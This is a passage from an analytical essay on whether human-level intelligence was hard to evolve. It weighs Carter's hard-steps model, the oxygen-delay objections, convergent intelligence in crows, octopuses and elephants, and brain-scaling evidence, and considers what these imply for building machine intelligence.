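| Second | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Third | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Fourth | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Fifth | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but in attempts where every lock opens within the hour, the two take about the same time on average. The easy locks take about as long as they usually do.

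These are averages, and a single history can differ from them widely. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) used this to argue that the origin of life may have been a hard step even though it happened early. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the first happens within 400 million years in about 31 per cent of successful histories, and within 100 million years in about 9 per cent. An early start for life is therefore only modest evidence that life starts easily.

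### How many hard steps

The time left on Earth gives a rough idea of the number of hard steps. If Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and will remain so for another 1.1 billion, *T* is 5.5 billion years, and 80 per cent of it has passed. If there were seven hard steps, the chance of finishing them by now, given that all seven are completed within *T*, is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing within 4.4 billion years, given success | Average time left over (millions of years) |
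|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2,750 |
| 2 | 64% | 1,830 |
| 4 | 41% | 1,100 |
| 7 | 21% | 690 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 260 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 54 |

Four hard steps fit the time left best, but one or seven are also quite compatible with it. A hundred are not, because humans would then have appeared with very little time to spare. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, luck therefore can't have sped up hundreds or thousands of separate steps. This counts against the idea that the brain needed a hundred improbable inventions, but it doesn't limit the number of easy steps. A thousand steps in a row, each taking a million years on average, would take about a billion years on almost every planet.

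The estimated number of hard steps depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable. In 1983, Carter expected about 5 billion more years and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot in about a billion years, and Carter raised the number to between four and eight in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before land plants die out. If 1.9 billion is right, two or three hard steps fit best.

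### Where the hard steps could be

Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence. The other six would then fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls in the 7 million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees is about 1 per cent. So there has probably been at most one hard step since the split. The last step could have happened that recently, because observers appear as soon as it is complete.

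The same calculation gives a looser limit on the number of hard steps in the whole history of brains. If neurons are 600 million years old, the expected number of the other six steps since then is 0.8, and the chance of more than two is about 4 per cent. Most of the hard steps, if there were any, therefore probably came before brains.

Carter's list has six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation. Only the last is directly about intelligence, so the difficulty of the other five shouldn't discourage anyone trying to build machine intelligence. However, Carter chose steps that look important to biologists. A hard step could equally have been an obscure change in how nerve cells connect that left no fossils and that no one has listed.

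One hard step in the brain could also be enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Kosoy's hard module, for example, would count as a single step, and we can't tell from the spacing of the steps how much luck it took. But such a step may be simple for an engineer, like the compass that needed only two mutations.

The limit on recent hard steps also assumes that completed steps are never undone. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds catastrophes that can undo a step. If Hanson's lock-picker set off an alarm every ten minutes, on average, that closed the last three locks again, she would succeed only if she happened to open those three in quick succession. Similarly, if catastrophes destroy complex life more often than simple life, the hard steps in successful histories come closer and closer together towards the present.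 Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the last 500 million years may contain hard steps that biologists have overlooked. Some of these could have been in the brain.

### How hard the steps might have been

Carter's model assumes that some steps were hard and estimates how many. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses the steps first and estimates how long each would take on average. Its largest model has four steps: life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. In the paper's main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago and sex 1.2 billion years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for another billion years.

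They begin with almost no opinion about the average waits. For each step, every tenfold range is equally likely, from about five minutes, a generous limit based on how fast bacteria divide, up to 10^19 years. They then use Bayes' rule to update on the dates. Because only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to collect the dates, they divide the probability of the dates by the probability of success:

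P(dates | average waits) / P(all steps within Earth's habitable life | average waits)

As the average waits grow, both probabilities shrink, but their ratio approaches a constant. The dates are therefore strong evidence against very short waits but no evidence against extremely long ones. The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has at least the stated chance of producing intelligence, before and after taking the dates into account.

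| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% before, 2.6% after | 66% before, 25% after |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% before, 0.2% after | 51% before, 6% after |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% before, 0.03% after | 39% before, 1.4% after |

Much of this seemingly overwhelming evidence that intelligence is rare comes from the upper limit of 10^19 years on each step's average wait. The dates rule out short waits, but the average could still be anywhere from about 10^9 to 10^19 years, a span of ten tenfold ranges. Only about one of those ranges gives a step a good chance of happening on Earth. By this rough calculation, all three steps fall in that range about one time in a thousand, close to the 0.2 per cent in the table.

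Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of limit is disputable, and they calculate how low it would have to be to change the result. In the three-step model, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years for even a tenth of the probability to go to average waits that give intelligence more than a 10 per cent chance. They consider such a limit unrealistically low. A step that needs a precise combination of many parts, each useless alone, could easily take longer than 10^19 years. But nobody knows whether any of the four steps was like that. If each came about through useful intermediate stages, such long waits would be much less plausible.

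Evidence that a step had happened twice would rule out an extremely long typical wait for it. Discovering that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would do the same for the origin of life. Finding complex cells 3 billion years old would not rule out a long typical wait for them, because a step that usually takes over a trillion years could still, by luck, have happened that early.

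Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. In the model, a planet that stays habitable 200 times as long as Earth is 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as Earth, we should expect to live on one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes them at least 10,000 times less suitable. This prediction depends on counting us among observers who would mostly live in the far future, because no planet is yet much older than 13 billion years.

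Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the paper for Inference, objects to the assumption that intelligence elsewhere requires similar steps. Complex cells, sex and human intelligence arose in our lineage, and hundreds of other lineages on Earth never went through these steps. He compares the calculation to using the history of English vowels to predict when the same vowels will shift on another planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, most observers would have evolved by one, and we would probably find such a route in our own past. This reply is fair, but it assumes that we are typical observers. They also accept that anyone who adopts SIA will reach nearly the opposite conclusion about rarity, because SIA so strongly favours easy steps.

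### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues suggest that there were no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are evidently not hard to evolve. Each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that a step is improbable, but a probable step can also look unique.

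One possible reason a step appears to have happened only once is that the other cases died out. Plants owe their chloroplasts to an ancestor that took in a photosynthesising bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would not know about it.

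The first lineage to take a step can also stop others from following, either by occupying the available niche or by changing the planet. For example, life probably needed surroundings without oxygen to start, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air. Humans may have driven other hominins to extinction before those species could build civilisations. These examples make uniqueness much weaker evidence of a hard step. But they don't show that any of the five steps was easy, and chloroplasts aren't one of the five.

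If the steps were easy, something else must have delayed them, and Mills and colleagues mainly blame a lack of oxygen. Early Earth had almost none in its atmosphere. They compare how much each step needed with when the air contained that much:

| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
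| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but probably not before about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88% | About the same time as for humans |

The figure for humans comes from the highest settlements where people live permanently. By this measure, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. The figure for animals is much less certain. In one experiment, yeast that forms clusters of cells grew much larger clusters both without oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but the clusters stayed close to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen may therefore have been worse for early animals than none, although their ancestors could probably stir the water around them, which yeast can't do.

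Oxygen is a much less plausible explanation for the timing of the two earliest steps, since life began without it and photosynthesis produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for the photosynthetic bacteria that release oxygen, which can't grow above about 73°C. Some chemical evidence indicates that the early seas were above 70°C, though many climate models give much lower temperatures.

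Their explanation also requires that oxygen was likely to rise. Once photosynthesis began, oxygen may have built up within about 100,000 years, or only after hundreds of millions of years of slow changes in Earth's crust and mantle. Either way, the rise may have required only time. If it was improbable, there were still hard geological steps.

Carter had already considered the oxygen argument. If the habitable period began less than a billion years ago, when oxygen became plentiful, and will last about another billion, one or two hard steps would fit best. But he thought it more likely that a hard step, the evolution of sex, caused oxygen to rise. Sex would have led to more varied forms of life, and more carbon would have been buried in their remains, leaving more oxygen in the air. If so, the timing of oxygen's rise depended on a lucky event in biology.

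### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that a lack of oxygen or something similar could have delayed each step, but he thinks this leaves two facts unexplained. First, the gaps between the major steps are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left. Carter's model predicts this, but Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if Mills's account were right. Second, the universe looks empty. Hanson estimates that a civilisation visible from far away arises about once per million galaxies, so something on the way to such a civilisation must be very improbable.

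The even spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The gaps between the five candidates that Mills and colleagues list average 840 million years, with a standard deviation of 200 to 400 million. Carter's model predicts somewhat less regular spacing. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap should be about 85 per cent of its average, or roughly 700 million years. All four gaps in the list last at least half a billion years, which under the model would happen in only about one successful history in ten. This regularity may be chance, or it may reflect how the candidates were chosen, since even spacing had become one of the criteria for a hard step.

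The time Earth has left is a better argument for hard steps, but oxygen weakens it considerably. If low oxygen kept humans from evolving until 400 million years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, we appeared 27 per cent of the way through the period in which we could have evolved. That isn't late, so it suggests there were few hard steps in that period. Given that evolution completes the steps within the period, the chance of finishing by now is 27 per cent for one step and 7 per cent for two. This doesn't explain why oxygen took so much of Earth's habitable life to build up. Perhaps it usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, and Earth was lucky.

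Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. It gave much more weight to short waits, but still put the probability that intelligence had less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving at over 60 per cent. This is a weak reply to Mills, because the new version allows the same enormous range of waits as the old one.

The empty sky supports Hanson's claim that something is improbable, but it doesn't show that the improbable thing was a step in evolution. He accepts that it could be a "try-once" step, in which a system settles permanently into one state. Earth's size, composition and distance from the Sun are possible examples. The Great Filter may also come after civilisation arises. Mills and colleagues add that astronomers have searched very little of the sky in any detail.

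So the late arrival of humans is not good evidence for or against several hard steps. A combination of hard steps and environmental delays seems most plausible. Watson, who has long defended Carter's model, told Nautilus that the basic version ignores such delays, and he has worked on a version that includes them. The atmospheres of planets around other stars may help settle the matter. Mills expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on old planets like Earth, whereas Watson expects to find only the kind of atmosphere Earth had before oxygen rose. If Mills is right, that would rule out an important candidate for a hard step, the rise of oxygen. But finding oxygen on many planets would not show how often animals evolve intelligence.

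### From dolphins to humans

The last stretch of evolution allows a more direct test of how hard human intelligence was to evolve. According to *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. Dolphins became intelligent separately, so reaching their level from such an animal was probably not very hard. This leaves open how hard it was to get from dolphin-level to human intelligence.

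The common ancestor lived about 100 million years ago. Suppose evolution had about 1.1 billion years from then until Earth became uninhabitable. If the path to human intelligence contained a hard step that could have happened at any time in that period, then on a planet where the step does happen, it is equally likely to happen early or late. The chance that it happens in the first 100 million years is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the whole path was easy and normally takes less than 100 million years, human intelligence was almost certain to appear by now. Its appearance by now is therefore about 11 times as likely if the path was easy, and someone who started with even odds should end up about 92 per cent confident that it was.

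This argument is stronger than the earlier one, which relied on how quickly apes became human. Selection effects can explain why we observe that evolution succeeded, but not why it succeeded so early in the time available. The argument also counts against Kosoy's model, because if the hard module were as rare as the model assumes, it should usually have arrived much later.

Starting the clock 100 million years ago is generous to the hard-step view, since the common ancestor was nowhere near as clever as a dolphin. If animals became clever enough for the last step only 20 million years ago, the chance of success so soon falls to about 2 per cent. The period that remains could be much shorter than a billion years, however. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that large, clever animals had only 200 million years in all, perhaps because catastrophes would have wiped them out. The chance of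 early success then rises to

0.8 × 1/11 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 17 per cent.

The easy path is now favoured by about 6 to 1, which takes someone with even odds to 85 per cent.

Perhaps only one clever lineage in a thousand ever develops technology, and elephants, whales and crows may never have been on the way to it. The calculation also works for this possibility, with lineages in place of years. If Earth would have produced 30 clever lineages in its lifetime and success was very rare in each, then on a planet where one succeeds, it should be equally likely to be any of the 30. The chance that it is among the first three is only 10 per cent. The figure of 30 is a guess and depends on what counts as clever. If apes are the only animals that ever had both the brains and the hands for technology, there may not be many more such lineages to come.

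Even if the last stretch was easy, an earlier step may have made it easy. Shulman notes that the common ancestor of today's clever animals may already have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. If that design arose by luck, dolphins, octopuses and humans all inherited it, and we can't tell from the date humans appeared how improbable it was. An engineer who doesn't copy the design from a living brain would still have to find something that does the same job.

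## How often intelligence evolved separately

The inference from dolphins to humans relies on how soon one lineage succeeded. Other clever animals provide a different kind of evidence, because our existence didn't depend on their becoming intelligent. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the selection effect guarantees only that human-level intelligence and whatever it requires evolved once, in our own ancestry. Toolmaking in crows, like sonar in bats, is therefore good reason to think the ability evolves fairly easily from whatever the animal's ancestors started with.

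Suppose that, besides our own, twenty lineages had a reasonable opportunity to evolve intelligence and three of them did. If each had a 15 per cent chance, three or more would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, three or more would succeed only about one time in 900,000. Twenty is a guess, but even if there were two hundred lineages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, three or more would succeed only about one time in 900.

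### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, whose descendants also include earthworms and nematodes. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, seven times as many as a mouse, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. Its central brain forms a ring around the gullet and has nothing like a cortex.

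Most reports of aquarium octopuses unscrewing jars and escaping from their tanks are anecdotes. Better evidence comes from Indonesia, where Julian Finn and colleagues (2009) filmed octopuses carrying halved coconut shells across the open sea floor. The shells slow the animal down and are useful only later, when it hides inside them. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball while untrained octopuses watched. The watchers then mostly attacked the same colour. Other researchers have questioned this result, partly because octopuses live mostly alone and rarely have others to learn from.

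The last common ancestor of crows and humans was a lizard-like animal that lived 300 to 320 million years ago. In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without being trained to, and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species routinely bending twigs, so Betty may have been applying a habit of her species rather than inventing a solution.

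Ravens seem to plan ahead. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught ravens to open a box with a stone tool, took the box away, and offered them a choice of objects. The birds usually chose the tool and used it when the box came back, even 17 hours later. Critics replied that the ravens may simply have come to like the tool because using it had so often brought them food. An experiment on scrub jays, which belong to the same family as ravens, is harder to explain this way. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001) let jays hide food while another jay watched. Once alone, the jays moved the food to new places, but only if they had stolen food from other jays before.

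Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor only about 100 million years ago. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues put a large mirror in an elephant enclosure at the Bronx Zoo. One of the three elephants, Happy, repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror. In a later experiment, two elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring food within reach, and elephants that arrived first learned to wait for their partners. According to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, elephants are comparable to great apes.

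| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans (millions of years ago) | What that ancestor probably already had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 560 or more | Neurons and perhaps a very simple brain |
| Crow | 300–320 | A vertebrate brain, with the region that became the mammalian cortex |
| Elephant | about 100 | A mammalian brain with a layered cortex |

Elephants are mammals, as we are, so their intelligence is evidence only about how easily evolution can improve a mammal's brain. The octopus's lineage has been separate from ours for far longer, but its abilities are also the least like ours. Crows are the most informative of the three if their brains became complex independently, but biologists have argued about whether they did since the 1960s.

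### Whether birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it has become the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead. For the first half of the twentieth century, anatomists took this as a sign that birds act mostly on reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how Harvey Karten overturned this view. He traced the connections in the birds' dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. In 1969, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that the two structures had evolved separately.

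Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined the question with newer methods. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron: one receives it, one combines it with other signals, and one sends the result to other parts of the brain. To determine when each neuron had formed, the researchers gave embryos a chemical label that only dividing cells take up.

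The neurons in these circuits form in a different order in mice and chicks. In mice, other neurons of the cortex form before the receiving neurons, and the combining neurons form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. Chicks also have a second sensory circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, whose neurons follow neither order. Geckos have one circuit that forms much as in mice and another that forms much as in the chick's DVR.

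Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do similar work. This assumes that an inherited circuit would still develop as it did in the common ancestor. The assumption has some support, because the same labelling method had shown that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, forms in the same order in all these groups, so the method can detect an inherited structure. But some biologists think neurons with the same active genes share an origin even if they develop differently. The gecko's mouse-like circuit may also be a remnant of something the common ancestor had and birds later changed.

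*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compares the cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have mostly diverged, except in the regions that correspond to the hippocampus. Zaremba and colleagues also found that bird neurons from two different parts of the pallium come to use very similar genes late in development. Similarity between adult neurons is therefore weak evidence of a shared origin. But if evolution can change how a neuron develops without changing the result, a difference in development is also weaker evidence that two circuits evolved separately.

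The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. Inhibitory neurons were again very similar in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different. The closest match was between one group of bird neurons and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

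Specialists still disagree about which of the old theories is right. Quanta Magazine quotes one who thinks Puelles was right, one who thinks the results are closer to Karten's view, and a leader of two of the studies who thinks both were right. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the chick, mouse and gecko study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits the evidence well, because both kinds of wing are modified versions of a front leg that the common ancestor already had. Birds and mammals likewise seem to have inherited a pallium, most of its inhibitory neurons and many of the genes that control it, and then built their more complex circuits separately.

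Much of what they inherited is even older. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* finds strong similarities between the forebrain cells of a fish and those of salamanders, turtles and songbirds. The part of a crow's intelligence that evolved separately is therefore the arrangement of its neurons more than the neurons themselves.

All three studies used chickens, not crows, and the circuits that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced process sensory information. According to *Conscious birds*, the bird pallium has layers and columns like those of a cortex only in its sensory areas. The areas ravens use to plan may have diverged further from ours, which would make their abilities even stronger evidence of separate evolution, but these studies can't settle that.

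Maria Tosches, a neuroscientist who wrote a commentary on the studies, told Quanta Magazine that vertebrates have only a limited number of ways to build an intelligent brain. If evolution reached nearly the same circuit twice, the circuit can't have been very hard to reach from the ancestral brain, even if good designs are scarce. Octopuses are intelligent without this circuit, so the range of possible designs is probably wider than it appears from vertebrates alone.

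### How many neurons fit in a brain

A bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün pointed out to Quanta Magazine. This is partly because bird brains contain far more neurons than their weight suggests. Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a quick way to count neurons. She turns a brain into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains the ones from neurons, counts those in a few drops and multiplies to estimate the total.

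Her counts show that brains of different animals grow by different rules. If *M* is the mass of a brain and *N* its number of neurons, then roughly

*M* = *k* × *N*^*a*,

where *k* is a constant for each group of animals. The exponent *a* is about 1.6 for rodents and 1.1 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 40 times as heavy, because the average neuron is larger and takes up more room. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 13 times as heavy.

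The capybara, a large rodent, has a heavier brain than a capuchin monkey but less than half as many neurons. The raven figures in the table come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), who used the same method on birds.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex, or a bird's pallium (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Capuchin | 52 g | 3.7 | 1.1 |
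| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 28 (estimate) | about 7 |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 | 16 |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 | 5.6 |

A raven's pallium has about as many neurons as a capuchin's cortex, although its brain weighs about a quarter as much. That largely explains how a raven can compete with a monkey, but it doesn't fully explain how one could compete with a chimpanzee, which has about six times as many neurons in its cortex. Either the raven uses its neurons more efficiently or the tests miss much of what chimpanzees can do.

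The same rules allow a simple check on the human brain. Starting from the capuchin, a primate brain with 86 billion neurons should weigh

52 g × (86 / 3.7)^1.1 ≈ 1.7 kg,

which is close to the actual 1.5 kg. Starting from the capybara, a rodent brain with as many neurons should weigh

76 g × (86 / 1.6)^1.6 ≈ 45 kg,

or more than half the weight of an adult human. Herculano-Houzel (2009) concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as we should expect for its size. If that is also true of how it works, the important invention was a primate brain that could grow without becoming impossibly heavy, and the rest was mostly enlargement.

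Neuron counts don't always match intelligence, though. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Herculano-Houzel therefore thinks that neurons in the cortex matter most. People born without a cerebellum can usually walk and talk, if clumsily, which gives her view some independent support. But in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. They used a different counting method, which may explain some of the gap. If their estimate is even roughly right, the number of neurons in the cortex can't fully explain human intelligence.

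### Whether humans have something new

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. In their view, many animals notice that two things look or behave alike, but only humans reason about abstract relations. Most people can see, for instance, that a key is to a lock as a tin-opener is to a tin. A chimpanzee called Sarah apparently solved some analogies like this in 1981, but Penn and colleagues think she could have used simpler strategies. Language is a clearer difference, because apes have learned hundreds of signs or symbols from people but none has learned to build sentences as freely as a young child.

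The human brain also differs from a large ape brain in ways that a neuron count doesn't measure. James Rilling and colleagues (2008) found that a bundle of fibres connecting two areas important for language extends much further in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. Humans also have extra copies of a gene called *SRGAP2*. When Cécile Charrier and colleagues (2012) gave mouse neurons one of these human-specific copies, the neurons formed more connections and took longer to mature.

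Neither finding shows that the change was hard for evolution to make. Lengthening a bundle of fibres or slowing the growth of connections looks like an adjustment to an existing brain, and the small genetic difference between humans and apes could easily account for it. But a small change can still be improbable. If one rare alteration in wiring made language possible, the human brain could have the weight and neuron count of a scaled-up primate brain and still have required extraordinary luck. The scaling rules make a gradual route from ape to human more plausible, but they don't rule out something like Kosoy's hard module.

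### Sutton's squirrel

In a conversation with Patel in October 2025, Karpathy said he was surprised that intelligence had evolved at all. Of a thousand planets like Earth, he would expect many to have bacteria but few to have a species that accumulates knowledge. He suggested checking this intuition by looking at how long evolution seemed stuck before each advance and how many times intelligence appeared. Bacteria existed for some two billion years without producing anything more complex, whereas animals have existed for perhaps a tenth of Earth's history. He took ravens, whose brains are quite unlike ours, as slight evidence that intelligence had arisen several times.

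According to Patel, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton said that an AI as intelligent as a squirrel would be most of the way to human-level AI. Patel added that evolution reached squirrel intelligence "right after the Cambrian explosion 600 million years ago", as soon as there was enough oxygen. If so, evolution found the main algorithm for intelligence almost immediately, and engineers might find it easily too.

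The dates don't support Patel's claim. Most of the main animal groups first appear as fossils in the Cambrian explosion, around 540 to 520 million years ago. The seas then contained trilobites, worms and small, jawless fish-like animals. The common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 200 million years later, and the first mammals appeared a little over 200 million years ago. The oldest known squirrel fossils are only about 36 million years old. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues describe the neocortex, which a squirrel relies on for much of its behaviour, as specific to mammals. Patel's claim is therefore wrong by more than 300 million years even if any early mammal counts as a squirrel, and by almost 500 million if only squirrels do.

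Patel may have meant something simpler than a whole squirrel, such as the ability to learn from reward. Insects and fish both have that ability, so it may well go back to the Cambrian or earlier. But a squirrel can do much more, such as finding many of the thousands of nuts it hid months earlier and correcting its leap to an unfamiliar bendy branch within a few attempts. If early animals had only reward learning, how quickly they acquired it is little evidence of how hard it was to get from there to a squirrel. The half-billion years that followed don't show that this was hard either, since selection for greater intelligence may have been weak for most of that time.

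Sutton's remark doesn't depend on Patel's dates, and measured in years it fits the record quite well. Humans and squirrels last shared an ancestor about 90 million years ago. If neurons are 600 million years old, about 85 per cent of the time between the first neurons and humans had passed by then. But years are a poor measure of difficulty, as Brooks's similar argument about robots showed. Squirrels are rodents, and at the rodent rate of scaling, a squirrel brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh tens of kilograms. That wouldn't matter to an engineer who had copied the squirrel's algorithm, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. But for evolution, a squirrel was further from human intelligence than a monkey with the same number of neurons.

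Language models also learned to prove theorems before any robot could match a squirrel's abilities in a tree, so machines can reason abstractly without first matching a squirrel, at least if they can learn from human text. Sutton could still be right that an artificial squirrel would quickly lead to a machine that learned everything for itself, but nobody has built an artificial squirrel to test this.

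### What separate evolution rules out

Shulman and Bostrom use these cases to rule out particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one stage was extraordinarily hard. She assigns 10 points to the stages before the worm-like ancestor, 10 to the stretch from there to a crow or an elephant, and 20 to the rest of the way to humans. If the animal cases convince her that the middle stretch was not extraordinarily hard, she should drop its 10 points and rescale the rest, which lowers the probability from 40 per cent to 30/90, or 33 per cent. The fall is larger for someone who expected most of the difficulty to lie in the middle stretch.

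This comparison doesn't test how hard it was to evolve the traits that all clever animals inherited from a common ancestor. In Patel's *Nick Lane*, the biochemist Nick Lane argues that complex cells, which arose only once, were the real bottleneck for life elsewhere. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited such cells. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about neurons, which might be much harder to design than they look. They cite the eye as a precedent for a hidden advantage in the common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages but always use light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes that the ancestor already had.

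Comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, may weaken this worry. Their nerve net is so unusual that some biologists think their neurons evolved separately from those of other animals. In 2023, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that part of this net consists of fused cells rather than separate neurons with gaps between them. The question is still open, because the common ancestor of all animals may have had neurons that sponges lost and comb jellies altered. If nervous systems did evolve twice, they are unlikely to have depended on extraordinary luck.

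A clever animal may also have a brain that can't be developed much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which are useless for other problems. The worry is realistic, since even rodents, which have a neocortex, have brains that scale badly. Octopuses may face a stricter limit because their nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrates. Without it, a fibre has to be thick to carry signals quickly, so a much larger octopus brain would have to be either slow or very bulky.

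The dense packing of neurons in a raven's brain fits Patel's suggestion that birds have the right kind of brain but not the right niche. But the packing shows only that the brain could evolve to hold more neurons. Nobody knows whether a raven with ten times as many neurons would reason better or only remember more places where it hid food.

### Why there is only one technological species

The last stretch to human-level intelligence could still have been easy even though only one species completed it. Shulman and Bostrom argue, as Mills and colleagues did for other unique steps, that the first species to succeed probably prevents others from following. Humans have taken over the role of tool-using animal across the whole planet, so a civilisation would usually find itself alone even if its kind of intelligence evolves easily.

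A rough calculation supports them. Suppose ten lineages are as clever as crows or apes, and each takes 50 million years on average to produce a technological species. The first success should come after about 5 million years. If that species needs 300,000 years to dominate the planet, the chance that one of the other nine lineages succeeds in the meantime is only about

9 × 0.3 / 50 ≈ 5 per cent.

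On this assumption, we should expect to be alone about 95 per cent of the time, so being alone is very weak evidence that the last stretch was hard.

Pre-emption explains why no other species developed technology after humans, but not why none did so before them. If those ten lineages had been clever for 20 million years, the chance that none would have developed it is about 2 per cent. With an average wait of 500 million years per lineage, that chance rises to 67 per cent. The absence of earlier civilisations therefore suggests that a typical clever lineage would take a long time to develop technology, perhaps because it lacks hands or selection pressure for a larger brain. But at that slower rate, one of the ten would usually succeed within about 50 million years, well within the time Earth probably has left.

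Neanderthals come closest to a second case. Their line separated from ours more than half a million years ago, when brains were smaller than they are today, and both lines later evolved brains of about modern size. Neanderthals made complex tools and used fire, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread into Europe. This may be an example of pre-emption, though small populations and a changing climate may also have contributed. Their large brains are evidence that the final enlargement was easy to repeat. But both species started from an ancestor that already had a large brain, hands and stone tools, so they don't show how often evolution would produce such an ancestor.
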